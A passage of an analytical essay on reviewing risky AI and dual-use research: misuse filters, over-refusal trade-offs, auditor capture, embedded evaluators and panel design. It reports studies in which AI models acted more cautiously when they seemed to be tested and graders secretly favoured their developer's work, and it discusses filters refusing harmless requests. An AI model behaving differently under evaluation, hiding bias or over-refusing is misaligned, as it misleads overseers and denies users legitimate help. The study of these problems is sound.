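Another scientist spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, a subject close to the H5N1 research that the NIH had once funded. The filters restricted the scientist to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that these models had given limited help. In the other three cases, the filters let most of the work through. One user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, and two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mainly for medical purposes.

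Anthropic wrote of the scientists it banned from Claude, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It withheld their names partly because it was uncertain of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. It could ban them without knowing their aims because they had all evaded its rules on which countries may use Claude. The evasion is weak evidence of bad intent, because a scientist in an excluded country has to evade the rules even to ask a harmless question. One researcher's instruction to describe the toxins only vaguely in official progress reports is more suspicious, though it might have had an innocent reason such as confidentiality.

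The report is therefore good evidence that people seek help with dangerous research and disguise it, but it doesn't show how often Anthropic stops the wrong people. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from the five cases without knowing which, if any, were true alarms. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's interpretation of the cases because only Anthropic has the conversations. The company concluded that it could safely offer its strongest biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users, because a filter cannot detect a user's intentions.

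### When a refusal is right

A reviewer who refuses many harmless requests may still be making the right decision, since a refusal can be reversed later and a release often can't. Crootof accepts this argument for caution but warns that a strong version of it would paralyse useful work, and she counts the benefits lost by not publishing among the things to weigh. Concern about biology is also common among people whom nobody would blame for a refusal. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. (Selgelid would reply that security experts lean towards security.)

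How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how rare and how harmful the dangerous requests are. Suppose that about one request in 10,000 is dangerous. A strict filter catches 90% of the dangerous requests and blocks 40% of the harmless ones, while a lenient filter catches 85% and blocks 5%. On the measure that Weidener and colleagues use, the lenient filter scores 0.80 and the strict filter 0.50. For every 10,000 harmless requests, the lenient filter wrongly refuses 3,500 fewer and lets through an average of 0.05 more dangerous requests. The strict filter is still the better choice if one dangerous request does more harm than 70,000 wrongful refusals. A request for help starting a pandemic could plausibly do that much harm, but a request for help writing a spam email clearly could not.

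Complaints from refused applicants don't show whether reviewers restrict too much, because applicants have a stake in the answer and even a perfect committee would disappoint some of them. *Ethics stifling research?* reports that clinical researchers at Leeds blamed ethics committees for oppressive paperwork and for stopping trials before they began, and that American ethicists replied that review protects both patients and research. Hunter gives the example of an international study whose researchers complained that a committee in New Zealand was overzealous. They may have been right, but the committee may instead have been the only one to notice the risks. A lack of complaints doesn't rule out excessive restriction either, because people who expect a refusal often don't apply.

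The clearest proof that a reviewer or filter restricts too much is another that catches as much danger with fewer false alarms, because then nobody has to decide how many refusals are acceptable to prevent a disaster. The fall in Opus 4.7's score is evidence of this kind, if one accepts how Weidener and colleagues classify dual-use requests. So is the improvement in Fable 5's filter, if it still stops dangerous requests, as Anthropic says it generally does. But the better filter took weeks to build, so it was not available at launch.

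Researchers could also follow rejected projects that go ahead anyway, in another country or with another company's model, and record the good and harm they do. This would reveal lost treatments and common injuries, but little about the risk of a rare catastrophe. To test whether blame makes reviewers reject more projects, an agency could give the same applications to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers. It would tell one group that it would publicise only harm from projects they approved, and the other that it would also publicise the benefits of projects they rejected. If both groups estimated the same risks but the first rejected more projects, the difference would be due to blame. The agency would still need an independent estimate of harm and benefit to judge which group had chosen better.

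## Reviewers who depend on those they review

Fear of complaints makes reviewers too strict only if the people hurt by wrong approvals complain the loudest, as the families of patients killed by a bad medicine often do. The same fear makes a regulator too permissive when it reviews a large company. If the company is wrongly refused, it knows what it has lost and has lawyers to complain on its behalf, while the people whom a wrong approval would endanger may never hear about the decision.

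The economist Clare Leaver modelled this behaviour in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009). Officials in her model want to seem competent, and their mistakes come to light mainly when the people harmed complain, or "squawk". An official who is unsure of the right answer can therefore protect their reputation by choosing whatever keeps the best-organised party quiet, even if nobody offers a bribe or a job. Leaver's evidence, from the state commissions that regulate American electricity companies, supports the mechanism but can't establish how strong it is in science or AI.

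Suppose an official cares only about avoiding a mistake that others can prove. If the company exposes 90% of wrong refusals, and only 10% of wrong approvals are discovered while the official is in office, the official will approve any release that is less than 90% likely to be harmful. If the figures were reversed, the same official would block any release more than 10% likely to be harmful.

Reviewers' dependence on those they review is one route to capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation tends to serve the industry it covers. The usual explanation is that a company has a great deal at stake in each decision, while a member of the public has very little. Reviewers may also rely on the reviewed party for fees or for access to what they are judging, and they may have friends there or hope to work there. Government reviewers answer to politicians, who may want the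 industry to do well.

### When the plant pays the auditor

The best evidence on how payment affects reviewers comes from factory audits. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid an audit firm, which measured pollution on three visits a year and reported to the state regulator. The court had foreseen the conflict of interest, so an audit team could cover at most 15 plants a year, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

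Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these safeguards did not work. Before their study began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told them that the audits were unreliable. Many auditors probably skipped some measurements, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. They reported that nearly three-quarters of plants were just below the limit, when only 19% were.

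The researchers and the regulator then tested a different system for two years on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
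| Re-checks | None that affected auditors | Independent engineers repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Pay depended on accuracy in the second year |

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system lowered that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. Reports still clustered just below the limit.

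The plants also responded, cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to the summary Duflo and colleagues wrote for policymakers. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for them. Better audits would have achieved little if the regulator had ignored them. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

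Every plant in the new system received the whole package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, re-checks and accuracy pay. Any of them could have helped. A plant couldn't dismiss an assigned auditor to get a more favourable report, and the higher fee covered the cost of taking the measurements and gave auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off. Re-checks made it riskier to invent a reading. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that accuracy pay had a separate effect in the second year, but this evidence did not come from a randomised comparison.

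A government that copied only one part might therefore get much less than 80%. The Illinois law on AI audits forbids payment that depends on the result, but the developer still hires the auditor. Auditors in Gujarat could see that an honest report might lose them next year's contract, even without a fee tied to the result. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar pattern in finance, where two agencies rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

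### Why smoke is easier to re-check

In Gujarat, a second team could usually return to the same chimney within a couple of weeks, repeat the measurement with the same method and compare the two readings. The legal limit was also a number. An assessment of misuse potential is a forecast of what strangers will do, and two honest evaluators can disagree because they designed their tests differently. Repeating a trial as large as Hong and colleagues' would also take months.

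An AI model may also behave differently when someone checks it. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, published in Scientific American, that the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the person asking appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said newer models no longer do, so evaluators are less likely to notice the problem.

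Random re-checks also work best when each auditor produces many readings. If an auditor invents ten readings and each has a 20% chance of a re-check, the engineers have an 89% chance of repeating at least one (1 − 0.8^10). An AI evaluator might assess two models in a year, and at the same rate the chance of a re-check on at least one would be only 36%. Regulators could re-check every assessment instead, but each re-check would need scarce experts and the company's permission to use the model.

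A second evaluator can check some claims about AI directly, by sending the same 500 dangerous requests to a model and counting how many its filter stops, or by inspecting records to see whether the company ran a test when it said it did. Such re-checks could catch an auditor who passed a broken safeguard, but they would do less about one who sincerely but wrongly concluded that few criminals could use the model's answers.

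### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators of AI have often depended on developers for access more than for money. A developer decides which model they see, for how long, and whether to invite them back. An evaluator who cares only about public safety might soften a criticism, believing that it can prevent more harm by staying involved than by publishing one harsh report and losing access. That belief may be correct in a particular case, but if every evaluator reasons this way, the public will hear about fewer problems than the evaluators find.

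In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a much closer arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called on each leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of its employees. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess both its finished products and how it trained its models. Amodei mainly wanted a way to verify that companies were slowing down as promised, but evaluators with this access could also see how a company reached its judgements about misuse. He pointed to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, and committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for its competitors.

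The case for the plan is that a brief test of a finished model misses too much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and a tester cannot see those procedures just by exchanging messages with the model. Apollo Research has an interest in the plan because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. Its example is still good, because the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

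Critics expect evaluators who share an office with a company's staff to adopt the staff's views. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors would get a badge and a desk and go to Friday drinks, until "the staffers become almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Neither meant that the evaluators would lie. The mock trials described earlier suggest that people could sincerely come to share a company's view after months in its offices.

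Duflo and colleagues note an older argument, which Loewenstein of the motorcycle experiments helped to develop, that auditors cannot psychologically stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The auditors in Gujarat became much more truthful when their incentives changed, but they spent about three days a year at each plant and had little time to form close relationships there. Their improvement therefore provides little reassurance that better incentives would keep more deeply involved auditors impartial.

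Chiodo also says that auditors can do nothing with a million documents and need access "to people, primarily". The conversations that inform an embedded evaluator could therefore also make it hard for them to criticise the company. Suppose an outside tester would notice 30% of a company's serious safety problems and report them all, while an embedded evaluator would notice 80%. The public would learn less from the embedded evaluator only if friendship kept them quiet about more than five in every eight of the problems they noticed. By that measure, even a badly captured evaluator could be worth having. The arrangement does more harm if people trust it too much, because they may take an embedded evaluator's silence as proof that all is well, which they would not do with an outsider who had only a few days.

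### The first embedded team

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to carry out the plan by giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team had six people, who received company equipment and desks. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It had also signed the September White House accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

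Those criteria cover financial ties better than friendships. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the writer SE Gyges (2026) argued that the answer was no, because METR had too few staff, was too close to the company and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The evidence of closeness came from METR's own disclosures that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally count as conflicted.

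METR deserves credit for disclosing its ties, but disclosure doesn't remove them, and a stricter rule might leave hardly anyone to do the work. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match each role in the team that builds the model. Such experts are few, many know one another, and AI companies want to hire them. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. A bank cannot send a government supervisor away for writing an unwelcome report, whereas Anthropic chose to invite METR and could end the arrangement. Ending it after a critical report would embarrass the company, which gives METR some protection, but only while people are paying attention.

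The right to publish is also limited. Amodei said that Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects decisions about redaction to be "political and commercial". The first large test came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

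That reason is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research would interest a competitor, but an outsider cannot check it. METR had negotiated the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is much better than unmarked gaps. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a reader's sympathies are most likely to influence their judgement when evidence is ambiguous. Outsiders have to trust METR's interpretation instead of Anthropic's. The assessment was not about misuse. Redactions might be even heavier in one that was, because a description of what a model can teach an attacker could itself be dangerous.

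That month, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators be one of five principles for AI legislation, which could give them the legal footing that METR lacks. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has also proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, so that companies cannot choose the most lenient one. Assignment, which was one of the four changes in Gujarat, would help with the choice of evaluator, but an assigned evaluator could still become friends with the developer's staff while working there.

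### A government tester close to the White House

A government body needs a budget, staff and political support, even though it does not need a company's fees. The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is an independent division of the Commerce Department. In an Associated Press story published on 8 November 2026, which appeared as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials described a recent request that CAISSI's officials report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions.

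An earlier account broadly supports this. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a 12 October story from the news website The Information. A White House official had told the website that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. The accounts differ on whether the officials would move or only report informally, and all rely on unnamed sources.

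Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, both of which it needs. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A director hired in April lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been acting director since.

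By August, CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why. Political pressure could explain this, but so could a staff shortage or the lack of a permanent leader. Lutnick's reported invitation came before Congress began asking questions, so the timing is consistent with interference but does not prove it. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions, but said in a statement that the president would ensure continued American leadership in AI.

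Whatever the cause, publishing nothing suits an official who wants to avoid complaints. Calling a model dangerous in a published report will upset its developer, and calling it safe may look foolish after an attack. If the report is never published, outsiders can't point out its errors. The official may still warn the developer or the White House privately, but the public can't judge whether the centre is too lenient or too strict.

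Political pressure can also work against release. The same White House could demand refusals after a serious attack, and CAISI's staff would then have the opposite reason to adjust their findings. Not all developers want a weak tester. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, perhaps because it wants a credible body to vouch for its models, or because it expects a federal tester to be easier to deal with than the alternatives.

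### Scientists reviewing scientists

Biology has relied on review by colleagues for longer. In 2014 the German Research Foundation and the German National Academy of Sciences, two leading professional bodies, argued for extending it to misuse and recommended that research institutions set their own rules for security-relevant work. Two years later they suggested that existing research ethics committees could review this work. The German Ethics Council, which advises the parliament and government, wanted legally binding rules and a national commission that scientists would have to consult. Several of its members went further and favoured a federal authority with the power to approve or refuse such research.

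Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, mostly agrees with the council. German ethics committees usually include a judge, an ethicist and at least three clinicians, and their main job is to protect study participants. They are well qualified to ask whether a patient has understood a consent form. On misuse, Salloch finds that they share the weaknesses Selgelid saw in scientists generally, an interest in seeing research go ahead and a lack of security knowledge. The committees also have no established links to the security agencies that could provide this knowledge.

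Salloch also argues that a profession's ethics mainly govern how its members treat their clients and one another, and that society lets a profession regulate itself because its members understand their own field best. Misuse usually involves people who belong to no profession and fear no professional sanction. Deciding how much danger the public should accept from such people therefore falls outside the professional authority of doctors or biologists.

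Her criticism is compatible with the evidence that ethics committees delay medical research too much, because the same committee can make both errors. A volunteer injured in a trial can complain about the committee that approved it. If the committee blocks a promising experiment, a colleague will certainly complain, but the victims of a future biological weapon cannot complain today. A committee that wants to avoid complaints would therefore be strict about consent forms and relaxed about misuse.

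Salloch predicts this from how committees work and whom they represent, and she does not show that any of them approved a study it should have stopped. By March 2018 some German institutions had created special committees for dangerous research, others had used their existing ones, and some had no plans to do either. At that point there was only anecdotal evidence about how the committees handled such cases. She would keep professional self-control for education, a culture of responsibility and advice to researchers who spot a danger in their own work, but she wants legal oversight for the riskiest research.

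### When the reviewer is an AI model

Developers already use AI models to grade other models' answers. AI models can read far more test results than human experts can, and they have no careers or workplace friendships to protect, but two studies from 2026 found that some favour the company that built them.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, gave AI agents files containing four answers to each question and asked them to pick the best. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the researchers labelled them at random as the work of two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models. A grader that ignored the labels would have chosen each label about 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 chose answers labelled as Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and those labelled as OpenAI's GPT-4o in 26%. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4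 favoured answers labelled as GPT-4o on everyday requests, but not on the proofs.

Beliefs about quality could explain part of this. Both agents also preferred the labels of more capable models, and a grader might sincerely think Opus 3 better than GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues therefore asked the agents to rate each model's capabilities, and the ratings did not match the pattern of choices. They conclude only that the preference may at least partly reflect loyalty to the developer. None of the text the agents wrote for users mentioned the labels, so a person reading only the verdicts would not have known of any bias.

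The bias extends beyond grading to the research a model cites. In one test, users considering a job offer asked for relevant research, and Claude Fable 5 sometimes cited a paper on how employees can make a dull job more interesting. It did so in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Each citation was relevant, and the bias became visible only when the researchers compared many answers. OpenAI's models showed no such preference, and Google's leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking companies by these results, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models first.

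In *Corporate Loyalty*, a larger, preregistered study, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other AI models scored how favourable each answer was. On the resulting scale, 0 meant no favouritism, and 1 meant that a company's models were always entirely favourable to it and entirely unfavourable to the others. The scores were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. The models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear favouritism.

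These effects are modest, and Finke and Casper could not tell what caused them. A company might deliberately train its models to protect its reputation, or it might bias them by accident, for instance by training them on text written by its employees. Among the four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest models showed the least. That might be real progress, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test. Small biases matter more in a model than in one human reviewer, because every copy of the model shares them and a vote among copies would not cancel them.

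Hiding the developer's name helps. When Betley and colleagues told the Claude and OpenAI agents to open only the columns that held the questions and answers, the preference disappeared in both. A vaguer instruction to load whatever was appropriate for a fair assessment removed it only in the Claude agent. Similarly, Finke and Casper found no favouritism in their scoring models, which had not been told who had written each answer.

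Neither study asked a model to judge misuse potential. The developer's identity is harder to hide in that task, because a risk report describes the company's policies, products and earlier models, and a reviewer could probably recognise the company from them. Using a competitor's model as the reviewer would avoid bias towards the developer, but could introduce bias towards a rival that gains from a harsh verdict. An evaluator could measure such bias by giving a model the same risk report many times, changing only the developer's name and identifying details, and comparing the danger ratings.

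## Designing review that neither side's interest decides

Almost everyone who knows enough to judge a dangerous AI system has some stake in the answer, so a review body can seldom find neutral reviewers. But it can organise the work so that no single interest determines the result. That means choosing who estimates the risk, who makes the decision, who pays the reviewers, what verdicts they can give besides yes or no, and what happens when they are wrong.

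### Separating the estimate from the decision

When the same people estimate a risk and decide on a release, they can adjust the estimate to suit the decision they want. If the limit is 1%, a reviewer who favours release can put the risk at 0.9%, and one who fears blame can put it at 1.1%. Giving the two tasks to separate groups makes this harder. The mock trials described earlier also suggest that nobody who has argued for or against the release should make the estimate. Brundage and colleagues note that businesses use a similar division in mergers. A "clean team" examines the other company's secrets but takes no part in decisions that this knowledge could distort.

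Estimators can still guess what the deciders will do with a figure and shade it accordingly. One remedy is to score their forecasts. The Brier score, a common measure, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but reports r should expect a score that is worse than an honest one by

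(q − r)²

Someone who believes 30% and reports 10% therefore expects to lose 0.04, but someone who believes a disaster has a 1% chance and reports 0.1% expects to lose less than 0.0001, despite understating the risk tenfold. Scoring thus gives people almost no incentive to report the risk of rare disasters honestly. It works better on questions that will be answered within months, such as how many of 20 novices will complete a laboratory protocol with the model's help. A good record on those questions is a reason to trust an estimator about disasters too, though the skill may not carry over.

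The estimators should also give the deciders a range and their reasons, because an estimate of 0.5% on its own looks the same whether it is based on a large trial or a guess.

### Mixed panels

A panel of scientists, security experts and members of the public should be less biased than a panel from any one profession. The H5N1 affair showed that a mixed panel isn't enough when someone else controls its agenda and options. Review went better in an earlier case, over recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. In June 1976 the NIH issued rules for this research, drawing on recommendations from a meeting almost entirely of life scientists. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing on the research the same evening the rules were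 issued.

The city set up a review board and threatened a complete ban if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. The board met in public twice a week all autumn. Scientists explained their plans to nonspecialists, and supporters of competing safety rules debated one another. In February 1977 the city council allowed the research on stricter terms than the federal ones, with a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

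Issues in Science and Technology credits public participation with building trust and concludes that self-policing is never enough, but the experience of one city, Cambridge, can't establish that much. Biotechnology might have flourished beside Harvard and MIT under any rules, and the absence of a disaster could mean that the inspections worked or that scientists had overestimated the danger. Residents also had an unusually balanced stake, since a leak would have harmed them and the research could bring them jobs. No local panel has that balance when it reviews a model whose weights anyone in the world can download.

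Eight months is too long to spend reviewing each model, but a panel could take that long to write rules for a whole class of models. It would also have to choose its voting rule carefully, because giving every member a veto blocks many good projects even when nobody is biased.

### Who picks and pays the reviewer

In Gujarat, false passes fell by about 80% after a reform stopped plants from choosing and paying their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues list several ways to do the same in AI. Insurers or customers in high-stakes industries could pay the auditors, or a regulator or industry body could collect a levy. They don't yet recommend any of these, because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they want progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting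 the money and distributing it as separate problems. A levy would achieve little if each developer still chose which auditor received its share.

Whoever takes over paying the auditors has interests too. A government pool could reward auditors who please ministers, and an insurer cares only about the losses its policies cover.

A rule against depending too heavily on one client is harder to apply in AI than in accounting. Outside AI, the usual limit is 10% or 15% of an auditor's yearly fees. An auditor paid equally by six leading developers, with no other clients, would get almost 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors who also have other kinds of clients.

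Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company but let other team members hold disclosed shares, because so many experts own them that a full ban might leave too few auditors. They would also let recent employees do narrow technical tasks. With these exceptions, a lead auditor might lead in name only while a conflicted specialist does the real work. Partly for this reason, they suggest that lead auditors sign their findings personally, which has improved results in financial auditing.

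### Mistakes in both directions

A review body will become stricter if it hears only about approvals that led to harm, and more lenient if it hears only from companies it refused. To correct for this, it could record what it expects from each decision, including the benefits lost by refusing, and have an outsider check these forecasts a year later against what happened. Many of the lost benefits will still be guesses, and most of the optimistic guesses will come from the developer.

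A second panel could also judge a random sample of cases without knowing the first panel's answer. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar check on whether auditors with the same evidence reach similar conclusions. If the panels can only approve or refuse, and they disagree on 30% of cases, one panel is wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least 15%. Agreement is less informative, because the panels may share a bias.

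Appeals can bias decisions towards approval if only the developer may appeal. Suppose a panel wrongly refuses ten good projects and wrongly approves ten bad ones. If appeals correct half of the wrong refusals, five wrong refusals and ten wrong approvals remain. American ethics committees have the opposite problem, since university officials can overrule their approvals but not their refusals. A fair system would also let somebody, such as a health agency or an outvoted panel member, appeal against an approval.

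Deadlines protect applicants from reviewers who avoid blame by never deciding. If a missed deadline counts as approval, the developer gains by answering questions slowly, and if it counts as refusal, the reviewer gains by waiting. The review body could instead pause the deadline while the developer prepares its answers, and pass overdue cases to another panel. Deadlines can also cause hasty approvals. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that medicines the FDA approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems than other medicines, though FDA staff disputed the data.

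Requiring written reasons makes it harder for reviewers to refuse out of fear alone. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to explain each conclusion, record the company's objections and their own replies, and send unresolved disputes to arbitration. In biology, though, a full explanation could tell an attacker what to look for. Saying nothing can also reveal information. When some American journals held back papers on nuclear fission around 1940, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed the gap, took it as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a serious possibility, and pressed Moscow to act. A review body could publish a short explanation and let only the appeal panel read the rest.

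### Between release and refusal

The H5N1 board eventually had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Staged release and vetted access give reviewers intermediate options when they can't agree on the risk. These options also reduce the temptation to exaggerate, because less depends on which side of a single threshold an estimate falls.

The middle option, a service open only to vetted users, can become permanent for bad reasons. It suits a cautious reviewer, who avoids blame, and a company that earns fees from it, while the users it turns away are scattered and have little influence. Reviewers would have to justify the restriction again if it had an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues similarly want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the system has changed too much for them to hold. Expiry dates work for a model on the company's own servers, but permission to publish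 weights cannot be withdrawn once the weights are out.

### Liability and insurance

Making developers pay for harm counters the bias that comes from bearing little of it. In the earlier model, making the developer bear half the harm corrected its threshold, unless it sincerely underestimated the risk or would go bankrupt before paying. Compulsory insurance could deal with both exceptions. That developer gains 50 units from a release. If it must buy cover for 5,000 units, an insurer that charges the expected loss will charge 50 units when the risk is 1% and 250 when it is 5%. The developer's optimism then hardly matters, because the insurer estimates the risk.

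The insurer's estimate may be poor, since there are few past losses to learn from. Causes are also hard to prove, especially once strangers have copied and modified a model. If investigators could trace only one disaster in five to the model that contributed to it, the premium at a 5% risk would be just 50 units, and the developer would gain from any release below that risk. Insurers may also refuse to cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests for such exclusions, and describe insurers as natural paymasters for auditors because they profit from accurate estimates. (Two of the paper's authors work for a company that insures AI risks.)

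Auditors can be liable as well. A small firm might avoid auditing the most dangerous systems for fear that a developer will sue over a critical report. Legal protection for auditors who follow good practice would help, but if the law protected both the auditor and the developer, nobody would compensate the victims.

### Declaring interests

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but it can make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed this with an experiment in which volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw the jar briefly from a distance, and each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely.

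When the experimenters paid advisers for the accuracy of the volunteers' guesses, the advisers' suggestions averaged about $16. When they paid advisers more for high guesses and kept this secret, the average was about $20. When they told the volunteers about the payment, it rose to about $24. The volunteers discounted the suggestions, but not by enough, so their guesses were less accurate with disclosure than without it. Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure raised the suggestions because advisers may feel free to exaggerate to someone who has been warned, and may also exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect.

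An auditor has a reputation to protect and can expect expert readers, so the effect may be weaker than it was in the coin-jar experiment. Disclosure can also work when people can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. Reviewers should therefore declare their interests before they start, to someone who can replace them. If those interests are disclosed only in the finished report, readers have to guess how far to discount its findings.

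### A request to publish a protein-design model

Suppose a start-up called Foldwright wants to publish the weights of a protein-design model and legally needs permission to do so. (The company and figures are invented.) Publishing would bring 100 units of benefit, and a disaster caused by misuse would do 10,000 units of harm. A service for vetted users would bring 70 units of benefit and carry a tenth of the risk, because Foldwright could screen users and their requests.

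Foldwright pays a fixed fee into a pool, and the review body draws two evaluation teams at random. The leader of one team declares that she helped design the company's filters, so the body draws another team. Both teams register their tests before they see the model. A separate group of scientists estimates the benefits, because Foldwright has as much reason to exaggerate them as to play down the danger.

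The company puts the chance of a disaster from published weights at 0.1%, the first team at 0.5% and the second at 2%. Foldwright has a week to correct errors of fact, and shows that an older public model performs one of the worrying tasks equally well. The second team lowers its estimate to 1.6%. The teams still disagree about how many people have the laboratory skill to use a dangerous design. The table shows the expected gain or loss from each option, with a much higher risk added for comparison.

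| Chance of disaster if Foldwright publishes | Publish the weights | Vetted service | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Foldwright) | +90 | +69 | 0 |
| 0.5% (first team) | +50 | +65 | 0 |
| 1.6% (second team) | −60 | +54 | 0 |
| 10% | −900 | −30 | 0 |

The vetted service does best on both teams' estimates, so the panel can choose it without deciding which team is right. Publishing the weights would be better only if the risk were below about 0.33%, where the extra 30 units of benefit exceed the extra harm. Society's threshold for publishing was higher in the earlier model, at 1%, because the only alternative there was no release. With the service available, the panel would also refuse release less often, because the service is better than no release as long as the risk from publishing the weights would be below 7%.

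A dispute about severity could matter more than the dispute about probability. If a disaster would do only 1,000 units of harm, publishing would be the best option on both teams' estimates.

A majority of the panel votes to permit the service for 12 months. Foldwright appeals, arguing that vetting takes six weeks and shuts out small laboratories, so the service is worth only 45 units. If so, publishing is slightly better than the service on the first team's estimate (50 units against 40) and much worse on the second's (a loss of 60 against a gain of 29). The appeal panel keeps the restriction but orders the company to vet applicants within a week. The health ministry could have appealed if the first panel had allowed publication.

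In the ninth month, a foreign competitor publishes an equally capable model. Withholding Foldwright's weights now protects hardly anyone, so at the yearly review the panel lets the company publish. The panel had expected a substitute to take three years, and it records the error to improve its later forecasts. Without the legal power to refuse, the panel could not have stopped Foldwright from publishing on the first day.

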